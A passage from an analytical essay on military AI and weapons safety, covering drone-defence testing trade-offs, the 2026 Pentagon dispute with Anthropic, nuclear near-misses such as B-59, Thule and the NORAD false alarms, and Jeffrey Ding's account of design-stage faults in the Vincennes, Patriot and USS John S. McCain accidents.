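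Drone defence is the clearest current example. Small drones are cheap, attackers change them often, and a base with no working defence may be in more danger than one with an imperfect defence. In a September 2026 memo on countering drones, the Pentagon treated delay itself as a risk.

Whether delay is the larger risk depends on how likely a fault is and how many lives are at stake. Suppose a new defence system would save two soldiers a month but might have a fault that would bring down a transport aircraft with 100 people aboard. Six more months of testing would reveal the fault. If the chance of a fault is 5%, the testing would save five lives on average, but 12 soldiers would die because of the delay. If the chance is 20%, the testing would save 20 lives on average and be worth the wait. Neither Hegseth's general ranking of the two risks nor the opposite ranking can therefore be right for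 every system.

Commanders can also limit how they deploy the new system instead of waiting or deploying it fully. They could send it first to bases with no friendly air traffic, or require a person to approve each shot until testers finish their work. These options are harder for an official to defend if superiors judge the programme mainly by how fast it deploys.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, KJZZ reports. A permanent command could build up expertise like that of submariners and carrier crews, with specialists who remember earlier failures. But it would also have an interest in showing that autonomous weapons work. Much will depend on whether its testers report to someone outside the command.

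### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also add caution, and in 2026 the Pentagon moved to limit that. In the January strategy, Hegseth told officials to use models free of company policies that "may limit lawful military applications" and to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to keep some restrictions on Claude because it had doubts about fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk over those restrictions. Sullivan points out that Claude was reportedly used at the start of operations against Iran less than a day later.

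The government has a good argument about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. A company that can forbid a lawful operation has a kind of veto over the chain of command. Commanders also need to know that they will not lose a tool mid-campaign because the supplier has changed its terms.

But a lawful use can still be unreliable. The developer knows more than its customer about how a model was trained and where it fails, so its reluctance is evidence about the product, even though it may also have commercial or political motives. The Pentagon could insist on making the decision and still treat the warning as a reason for more tests. By punishing the supplier, it may have discouraged other suppliers from voicing doubts. There is no evidence yet that they are holding back, and such evidence would be hard to find.

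Sullivan thinks the timing shows how deeply the military had already built Claude into its operations. It also weakens the idea that an armed force can stop using a model as soon as it has concerns, since the Pentagon evidently needed more than a day to end its reliance on Claude after calling the company a risk.

### Ukraine, Israel and China

Ukraine is Sullivan's clearest example of wartime experimentation. Brave1, a government-backed organisation that supports defence technology, runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine", in which foreign companies try their weapons at the front and get data from combat. Its head has advertised that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer if a weapon fails. That is true, but they also suffer when weapons arrive late, and their own government chose the programme. The companies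 risk little beyond money and reputation, so Ukraine has to judge for itself whether a product is safe enough.

Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Even if every target were lawful, he argues, total civilian deaths could rise sharply, because the law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm for each strike, not over a whole campaign. Commanders foresee many of those deaths, so they are not unintended in the sense used here. But mistakes also increase with volume. If 5% of targets were wrong, an office producing 50 a year would make two or three errors a year, while one producing 100 a day would make five a day. The real error rate is unknown and disputed.

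Evidence about China is weaker still. In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security predicted that China and Russia would field systems tested less rigorously than American ones. Chinese military writers have discussed a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions, but their writing doesn't show that China has removed safeguards to prepare for it. No outside auditor publishes findings on the Chinese military comparable to GAO's. American officials who justify speed by pointing to China are therefore responding largely to their own estimate of what China is doing, and Chinese officials may be estimating American behavior in the same way from public documents like the January strategy.

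## What the nuclear record shows about caution and luck

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident since 1945, and no government has fired one because of a false alarm. But armed forces have crashed bombers carrying hydrogen bombs, mistaken test data for a Soviet attack and lost track of six warheads for a day and a half. People who trust military caution and people who doubt it both cite this history, and Horowitz thinks the judgment about AI depends partly on how one interprets it. Adding AI to nuclear systems looks inherently risky if luck prevented accidental war, but the risk may be manageable if planning and training prevented it.

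### The Cuban crisis, October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Moscow kept most of its nuclear weapons in guarded stores, away from the bombers and missiles that would carry them. But naval crews took custody of theirs when they sailed (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*), and Soviet weapons did not yet have locks to stop a crew from using them.

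American ships and aircraft hunted the submarines for days. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of them, B-59. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he described compartments at 50°C or more, fainting sailors, and constant explosions from the grenades the Americans dropped to signal the submarines to surface. The crews had unreliable contact with Moscow and followed the crisis mainly through American public radio.

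B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment delayed him on the narrow stairs. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

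Central control failed here, because a captain who could not reach Moscow had a nuclear weapon and believed he was under attack. A second senior officer prevented the launch. He could as easily have sailed on one of the other three submarines, and the stairs were blocked by chance.

In 2002 the Archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: Annihilation narrowly averted*. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because it comes mostly from men who were not on the tower, and Arkhipov's own talk mentions neither his part nor the nuclear torpedo. He said that the searchlights briefly blinded the captain, and that by the time the captain could see again, it was clear the planes were not firing at the boat. But Arkhipov acknowledged that a captain might instinctively have dived and assumed he was at war.

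Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the US Navy forced another submarine to the surface on 31 October, still unaware that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

American forces also had lapses. On 27 October a U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew over Siberia, and the fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The next day a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Officers waited for an explosion, but none came. Sagan found that the radar operators had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

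Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972. Horowitz thinks those rules lowered the risk of accidental conflict, though only mildly. The Soviet navy had less chance to learn from the B-59 incident because the submarine commanders left it out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

### Thule, January 1968

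In the 1960s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One regularly circled above the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If SAC lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had failed.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on that bomber after a crew member put foam cushions near a heating vent. The crew bailed out, and one man died. The aircraft, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

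Ordinary fire safety had failed, but the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion. The bombs work only if their conventional explosive squeezes the core evenly from all sides. The designers had tried to ensure that an explosion starting at one point would push the core out of shape instead.

Where the aircraft crashed was a matter of luck. Sagan points out that if it had hit the radar station, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber whose crew was supposed to explain why the radar had gone silent. Officers in Nebraska could have mistaken that for the start of a Soviet attack.

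After the Thule crash, SAC almost immediately stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons, and the flights have not resumed. Two years earlier, a B-52 had broken up over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs had gone off. SAC reduced the flights after that accident but did not end them. By the time of the Thule crash, SAC also had many more missiles, so it lost less by ending the flights than it would have a few years before.

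Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never flew patrols with nuclear bombs aboard, so it had no accidents of this kind. But it lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea, with 25 weapons on them.

### The NORAD false warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning was hard to dismiss as a local fault because it also appeared at other command centres and fitted the pattern of an attack on American bombers, missiles and headquarters. Eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive.

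According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the missiles were part of a simulated attack from test software that had got into the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the error. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. The separation between tests and operations had failed, but officers could stop the response because satellites and radars had not detected any missiles.

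Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 missiles. He was about a minute from calling the president when he heard that it was a false alarm. The date of this well-known call is uncertain. The Archive's 2012 account puts it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980.

The June alarms had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of missiles it had detected, normally zero, to check that the line was working. Then a chip worth less than 50 cents began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what happened on 3 June:

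- At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
- At 2:27 SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.
- At 2:39 the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call, and at 2:49 it raised the call to a more serious level, although every command post reportedly thought by then that the data were wrong.
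- At 2:51 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.
- At 2:58 SAC ended its alert.

The fault came back on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same computers to find it. SAC sent its crews to the bombers again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call ended. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the president's command aircraft did not move this time.

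A check on the communication line had created a new way for the line to send false information. The officers could consult the sensors separately, which kept the error from going further. But they took half an hour to end the first June alert, when the information they needed was available within about three minutes. The procedures covered what to do if missiles appeared on the display, and apparently made it hard for anyone to say that the display was wrong.

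NORAD built a separate site for its tests after the November alarm and changed the message format after the June one. It also reacted more calmly in June, when it launched no fighters. The repairs seem to have lasted. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to further alerts.

Militaries took much longer to learn the broader lesson of keeping test data away from live warnings. The New Jersey radar crew had made a similar mistake in 1962, and Podvig describes a Soviet one. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Data from a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff in Moscow, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were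 due to land.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

In popular accounts, such as NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov ignored protocol and pressure to act quickly, and may have prevented a nuclear war by calling the alarm false.

Podvig thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The computer's alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, so Petrov's superiors could also have recognised it as false, and probably would have done so without him. If they had believed it, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command". In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically carry out a launch order, and this command would have made that possible. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to launch.

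Petrov still made a good decision. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and he reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was not very reliable. His report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion. The detection software failed as a safeguard when it misread a signal in difficult light. The most important safeguard that held was probably the Soviet decision in the late 1960s not to rely on launching on warning.

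This account is limited because Soviet records are sparse and we can't infer from a written procedure what frightened leaders would have done in the autumn of 1983. Still, it makes the usual story, that one man kept a computer error from starting a nuclear war, hard to accept.

A commission investigated the alarm and reported to the defence minister. In January 1995 the warning system reacted to another harmless object, a Norwegian research rocket. The system's operators had probably not received Norway's notice, and Norway changed its procedures afterward. The policy of waiting for explosions may be weaker now. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the actual procedures are probably much the same, but outsiders cannot verify this.

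### Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52, which was to take them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. Six of the missiles still had nuclear warheads. The flight crew and the teams that collected, moved and loaded the missiles should have noticed, but the officer who inspected them looked only at the ones without warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before airmen at Barksdale found the warheads.

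Several checks in a row failed, probably because each team assumed that the previous one had done its job. A routine inspection at the next base finally caught the error. The weapons' design also gave some protection, since the warheads were not armed and a crash would have been very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. A crash could still have scattered plutonium. The Air Force did not know for a day and a half that six warheads were missing.

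The flight was apparently the first in nearly 40 years by an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons. Ending the airborne alert had removed one danger but left crews with much less experience with live weapons. A Pentagon advisory board found that the Air Force's attention to nuclear work had declined sharply since the Cold War.

Defence Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's top civilian and top general in 2008, after officials discovered that the military had also sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake. The Air Force then put its bombers and land-based missiles under a new command. Even after these reforms, the Air Force found in 2014 that dozens of its missile officers had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

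### Design, procedure or one person's judgment

Petrov and Arkhipov are the best-known figures in this history, but individual judgment was clearly decisive at most once, aboard B-59. At Thule, the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1979 and 1980, officers ended the alarms by following a procedure for checking the warnings against the sensors. In 1983, Petrov used his own judgment, but a cautious launch policy was also in place.

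The clearest example of people departing from procedure dates from the mid-1970s, when, according to Podvig, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one centre obeyed. The officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. Their response to a false order is reassuring, but it leaves open whether they would have obeyed a real one.

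**The case for planning.** None of these failures got through every layer of protection. After the June alarms, Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president that there might well be more, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst who supports land-based missiles, makes a similar case in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*. SAC's orders also fit this view. Its commanders designed the alert so that they could start bombers' engines, a step that is easy to reverse, before they knew whether a warning was real.

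**The case for luck.** Sagan replies that the same alarms could have ended differently at a worse moment, for example during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. An overlap with a test was plausible. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes a Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands in March 1980. It led to a threat assessment conference because the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The chip failed less than three months later. If the two events had coincided, officers who checked the sensors would have seen a real launch.

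American alerts could also have alarmed the Soviet Union. Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether one side's alert could set off the other's, an American official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Planning and luck both contributed, in proportions that differ from case to case. The bombs at Thule and the sensor checks at NORAD worked as intended, and would probably work again in the same circumstances. Arkhipov happened to be assigned to B-59. The timing of the alarms is also hard to credit to planning. Those of 1979 and 1980 came when relations were bad but nobody expected war that night, which made officers more willing to doubt their screens. The false report of a missile from Cuba in 1962 came in the middle of a crisis and the officers still waited, but it involved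 one missile rather than 1,400.

### What a record without failures can prove

If an accidental nuclear detonation or launch has the same chance p of happening every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the bound is about 3.6% a year.

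The record therefore gives fairly strong evidence against an annual risk above 3.6%, but it cannot show that the risk is much lower. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without a failure would still be 44%, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 years would be 63%.

Analysts can also count near misses. If 20 events could have led to disaster and none did, the upper bound is about 14% per event. But there is no agreed list of near misses. According to a Senate report cited in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, fewer than 100 of which involved a potential threat to North America. If all 3,000 or so calls counted as near misses, the upper bound would be only 0.1% per call. Dividing the same history into smaller events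 does not add evidence of safety, because 3,000 calls at that rate would still produce three disasters on average.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The alarms of 3 and 6 June came from the same faulty chip, so they are closer to one trial than two. Militaries repaired some faults after each event, which should have lowered the later risk. Above all, the risk probably rises sharply in a crisis. Suppose it was 20% in each of three very dangerous years and 0.01% in each of the other 78. The world would still have had about a 51% chance of getting through all 81 years safely. The average risk would have been about 0.75% a year, far too low an estimate for the next crisis and far too high for an ordinary year.

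The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD did not record false messages caused by its own computers, although it later estimated that they happened two or three times a year. Little is known about accidents in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. Even a complete record would be biased, because if one of these events had started a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Anyone who studies the record will therefore find that the worst did not happen, however likely it was.

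Some risks can be judged on better evidence than the number of accidents. At Thule and Palomares, the conventional explosive in six bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Treated as six independent trials, these cases put an upper bound of 39% on the chance of a nuclear explosion per bomb, which is almost useless. But designers understood the physics and had deliberately set off the explosive at a single point in tests. Those tests and calculations, rather than a lucky absence of disasters, give confidence that a weapon meets the American standard of less than one chance in a million of a significant nuclear yield from such an accident.

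### How far the record applies to AI

The comparison is closest for AI in nuclear warning, where AI could remove one of the conditions that helped in the past. Podvig thinks Soviet officers were more willing to dismiss false alarms because they knew their equipment was unreliable. AI might produce far fewer false alarms, but officers might then be less willing to question those that remained. Better warning software would still reduce the danger if it cut false alarms by more than it cut officers' scepticism, but nobody has measured either effect.

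Officers would also need another way to check the warning. In 1980 SAC could phone NORAD, where staff could look at what the sensors had detected. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment from an AI system that NORAD did not understand either. The call might then not establish whether the warning was real. A government could avoid this by keeping a separate display of the raw sensor data and making sure officers practised using it.

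Political conditions have also changed. *Surviving the Unmanageable* argues that empathy, restraint and clear communication helped control Cold War crises, but that governments cannot simply transfer them to a more complicated world. During the Cuban crisis, leaders had days to exchange messages, but one submarine crew still relied on American radio for news.

The nuclear comparison is much weaker for most other military AI. The superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but very few people could authorise their use, and no one has used one in war since 1945. A military can protect such weapons with locks, guards, two-person rules and years of testing. It cannot give the same attention to thousands of cheap drones, and soldiers under attack cannot wait for a president to authorise each one. Horowitz himself writes that trust in systems that can launch nuclear weapons matters much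 more than testing and validation of regular ones. A good nuclear safety record is therefore poor evidence that a military will take similar care with a drone or a targeting program.

In one way, though, it is easier to learn whether common systems are safe. A drone defence fires so often that a military with honest records could estimate its failure rate directly, rather than infer it from a record of zero failures.

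Some of the nuclear safeguards could also be adapted for cheaper weapons. The most durable ones worked whether or not anyone was especially alert. SAC stopped flying armed bombers, and the Soviet Union made a launch order physically impossible to carry out in peacetime. A drone could similarly be built so that it cannot arm itself outside a set area or after a set time. But SAC gave up its flights after two crashes, at a time when it needed them less. A military that depends on an AI system to win battles would find it much harder to accept a limit that sometimes stops the system from working.

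## Whether errors enter before soldiers receive the system

Some of the most durable nuclear safeguards were part of the weapon's design. Designers can also build in faults years before a soldier uses the system. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that officials and contractors make the decisive safety choices about military software while writing its requirements and designing it. Operators have little say at that stage, and by the time they can be careful with the software, its worst faults may be too expensive to remove.

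Ding thinks high-reliability research and normal accident theory both start too late, after a military already has the technology. He cites a study of military aviation that placed 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions in the concept stage. The study dates from 1984 and doesn't show how much each decision mattered, but it is a reason to look for causes long before an accident.

### Waterfall development

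Ding mainly blames "waterfall" development, in which a programme completes each stage before it begins the next. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, testers try it, and the military sends it to units. Operators usually first see it during testing. In the alternative, called iterative or agile development, developers build a small part, let users try it, revise it and repeat the cycle every few weeks.

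Suppose the Army orders a new display for the gun that protects the air base and requires it to show each aircraft's height, speed and distance. Six years later, a sergeant at the trials complains that she can't see at a glance whether an aircraft is climbing or diving. The display meets its requirements, so the contractor has done its job. Changing it would mean new requirements, a new design and another round of tests. The programme may well put a warning in the manual and deliver the display as it is.

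Ding describes three ways this process can lead to an accident. One is a confusing interface, because designers rarely watch tired crews use it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told him that an insect landing on an early Patriot interface could change its settings. Hawley had found the problem in user tests, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the interface anyway.

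Developers can also miss or dismiss a hazard because they don't know how crews will use the system. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they assumed crews would restart the computer often.

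The last route is a hazard that operators do report, but too late for anyone to change the design, as with the sergeant's complaint.

In all of these cases, the software can meet every requirement and still contribute to an accident. Ding thinks waterfall development persists because established contractors profit from it and senior procurement officials have long been used to it. Some project managers also believe that strict requirements make software safer.

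### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, an airliner appeared on the radar of the *Vincennes*, which was in Iranian waters investigating reports that Iranian gunboats were attacking merchant ships. Operators mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter, and about four minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The Aegis system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

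One possible reason is the display. Aegis gave an aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with older versions of such equipment. He told Ding that in the mid-1970s he had argued for a rate-of-change indicator until he was screaming at his boss. His managers sensibly objected that the screen had little room, that more figures might overload the crew, and that the width of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. His supervisor also pointed out that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

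Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy the software requirements and then met with the Navy only once, for a few hours. The officers who commented were senior project managers who had no experience operating these systems.

Another explanation involves track numbers, the labels a radar system gives each contact. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby American ship, USS *Sides*, had labelled it 4131. Aegis may have matched both labels to one aircraft, kept 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have learned that the aircraft was descending. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, reconstructed this sequence in a 1992 thesis, but it remains only a possibility. The crew may instead have misread the airliner's falling distance as its altitude.

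The track number explanation fits normal accident theory best. Two ships' systems interacted in a way the crew could not see, during an encounter that left almost no time to investigate. Ding replies that specialists already understood the danger of reassigning track numbers automatically, and that Aegis should have alerted the operator whenever it reassigned one. If he is right, the designers could have foreseen the interaction that surprised the crew.

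High-reliability research draws attention to the crew's preparation. Few of the crew had used Aegis under such stress, and a colleague said that the officer directing the ship's weapons was so uncomfortable with computers that he covered his screen with sticky notes. The Navy's trials had also lacked realism. Government auditors found that Aegis crews could work out roughly when and from where a test threat would come. The auditors published this finding in a report on weapons testing three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished the interviews for it before the shootdown happened.

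Ding argues plausibly that even an excellent crew could have struggled with the display, but two of the causes he mentions in his notes had little to do with RCA. The captain's aggressive pursuit of the gunboats added to the time pressure, and Sagan has described the ship's rules of engagement as "hair trigger". With the same software, a more cautious captain might have had more time to find the mistake. The official report discussed the people on board in detail, referring to the captain more than 70 times, but never mentioned RCA. Ding corrects that imbalance, though he does not show that the display mattered more than the decision to chase the gunboats.

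### The Patriot fratricides

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 25%. The figure of two in 11 apparently leaves out a nonfatal incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery.

British investigators said that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but even a minute gives a crew little time to prove that a computer is wrong.

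Patriot's designers made the system largely automatic because a heavy missile attack would require that, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But in Iraq, crews who had learned to trust the software faced only nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

The strongest evidence for Ding is that people inside the programme knew about the relevant faults. They knew the friend-or-foe equipment was weak, and operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects on radar. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the misclassification problem and that operators' training never covered it. Testers had assumed that a crew would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested this. Over the years, officials tended to dismiss problems with human performance as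 training issues to be fixed later, and most never were.

Hawley is Ding's main source on Patriot, but he blames the Army's own habits just as firmly. He describes a culture in which crews were expected to react quickly and engage early, "trusting the system without question". He also says that training consisted of rote drills and that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports him. Crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. In the Tornado case, British officials said the American crew was inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped it identify the jet (The Register, 2004).

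High-reliability research can therefore explain much here. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. But an experienced crew that knew the system could misclassify aircraft might have refused to trust a lone contact, and commanders could have taught crews about this flaw without changing any code. Normal accident theory still best explains the F/A-18 shootdown.

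The investigators could not settle how much each cause contributed. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the board's report had confirmed that the system performed as designed. Even if it did, Raytheon and the Army could still be responsible for a poor design.

The Army responded with new software, which it tested in 2006. Hawley, whose team took part, wrote that fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still far too frequent in the trials. The test unit had also trained poorly, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. The official request to release the software mostly omitted these problems.

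### USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, although the destroyer's steering equipment was working throughout. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

According to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the crew was transferring control of the propellers from the helm to a neighbouring station, the lee helm, when a sailor accidentally transferred control of the steering as well. The helmsman, whose controls had stopped responding, thought the ship had lost its steering. Then the lee helmsman, following an order to slow down, reduced power on only one side because the controls for the two propellers were not linked. The uneven thrust pulled the ship to port faster. As the crew tried to recover, sailors at a third station, in the stern, briefly turned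 the rudder to port too. Pressing an emergency button on the bridge would have returned control to the crew and probably prevented the collision.

The crew was using touch screens that technicians had installed about a year earlier. The helmsman said the screen had many functions he did not understand, according to an investigation republished by gCaptain. The system kept reporting steering problems, most of them false alarms, and by March 2017 the ship's engineers were calling it "unstable", according to Acquisition Talk's *Is poor software design/testing the REAL cause of the USS McCain crash?* (2019). The captain did not understand some of the automated functions either. With advice from two other captains, he got used to running the ship in a backup mode, which removed a safeguard against moving the steering by accident.

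Ding makes a good argument here against high-reliability research, which values experienced people who find ways around bad procedures. The *McCain*'s experienced captain found a way around a bad system, but this made the ship less safe because nobody had explained to him what the backup mode turned off. The technical manuals were also poor. He could not see that a safeguard was missing in the software, whereas sailors on an aircraft carrier could see what a shortcut did.

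The NTSB weighed the causes differently. In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, it named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor. Investigators found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, but they left that out of the probable cause. They also found that sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued. The Navy's own summary, Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, lists the design among eight failures, most of which concern leaders, crew and procedures.

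The accident also fits normal accident theory because the ship was in one of the world's busiest waterways, where a small mistake could quickly become a disaster, and because letting crews control each propeller separately made the system more complex. But the flaws were predictable, since the touch screens conflicted with Pentagon design standards and with the principles of the Navy's own human factors specialists, whom the modernisation programme had not consulted.

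After the collision, the Navy surveyed crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would start replacing the touch screens on its destroyers the following summer, according to Professional Mariner. The same survey would have cost little in 2008, when the Navy announced the contract for the system, but it would not have reduced the crew's fatigue. To separate the effect of the screens from that of fatigue and training, investigators would have to compare the *McCain* with ships that had the same controls but better-rested crews.

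### The Kabul airlift

In August 2021, American forces and their allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in about 17 days. Planners assigned arrival and departure times with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that writes its own software. Its developers worked in short cycles and regularly asked planners to try their work. Kessel Run had replaced a programme that began with a 2006 contract to Lockheed Martin and still involved little contact with users ten years later.

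The software began to have trouble loading because the airlift involved 2,627 flights, many more than the system could comfortably handle. Within 12 hours, engineers had added computing capacity and made the display of missions more compact. They rehearsed the changes on a separate copy of the system, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed most.

Ding uses the case to show that early and constant contact with operators can prevent accidents. He argues that high-reliability research would not have predicted the success, since nobody had time to build years of practice in such a chaotic operation. But the software did fail under load, and Kessel Run's achievement was to repair it quickly. Nobody knows whether a conventionally built program would have caused an accident or only delays. Much of the praise comes from Kessel Run's former head and the general who led the mission.

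Perrow's theory may explain more of the success than Ding allows. The engineers had hours to work, and if the software failed, planners could probably have used slower methods for a time. A Patriot crew could not have waited 12 hours for a repair. Ding notes that the consequences of a mistake were also milder than in his other cases. For example, a transport aircraft might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and had to land in a country that would not accept its passengers.

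### What four chosen cases can establish

Ding chose three accidents that other scholars had used to support the older theories, so they are fair cases for challenging those theories. He wrote less about systems that had no accidents. Waterfall development was normal in the American military for decades, so most of the military's safe systems were developed that way too.

Suppose 95% of military software came from waterfall programmes and the method had no effect on accidents. There would still be an 86% chance (0.95³) that three randomly chosen accidents all involved waterfall software. So although the cases can show how a design decision contributed to an accident, they can't show how much more dangerous waterfall development is than the alternative.

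All four cases are American, mainly because Ding had access to American records and witnesses. Some witnesses were recalling events from long ago. Jaffe, for example, spoke to Ding in 2023 about an argument from the 1970s, after a famous disaster had apparently proved Jaffe right. The auditors' report on Aegis testing is better evidence because the auditors gathered their information before there was a disaster to explain.

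Ding thinks a poor development process can create the complexity that Perrow worried about and leave operators unable to do what high-reliability researchers expect of them. He does not claim that these older theories are wrong. His argument is convincing for the *McCain*, where the software confused even an experienced captain. But it also makes his theory harder to test, because something in the design contributes to almost any failure by a crew.

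A better test would compare systems that do the same job, some developed with early input from operators and some without, by counting dangerous errors per thousand hours of use. The military may soon have the data, since it is moving major systems such as Aegis toward continuous updates.

### Whether faster development reduces risk or moves it

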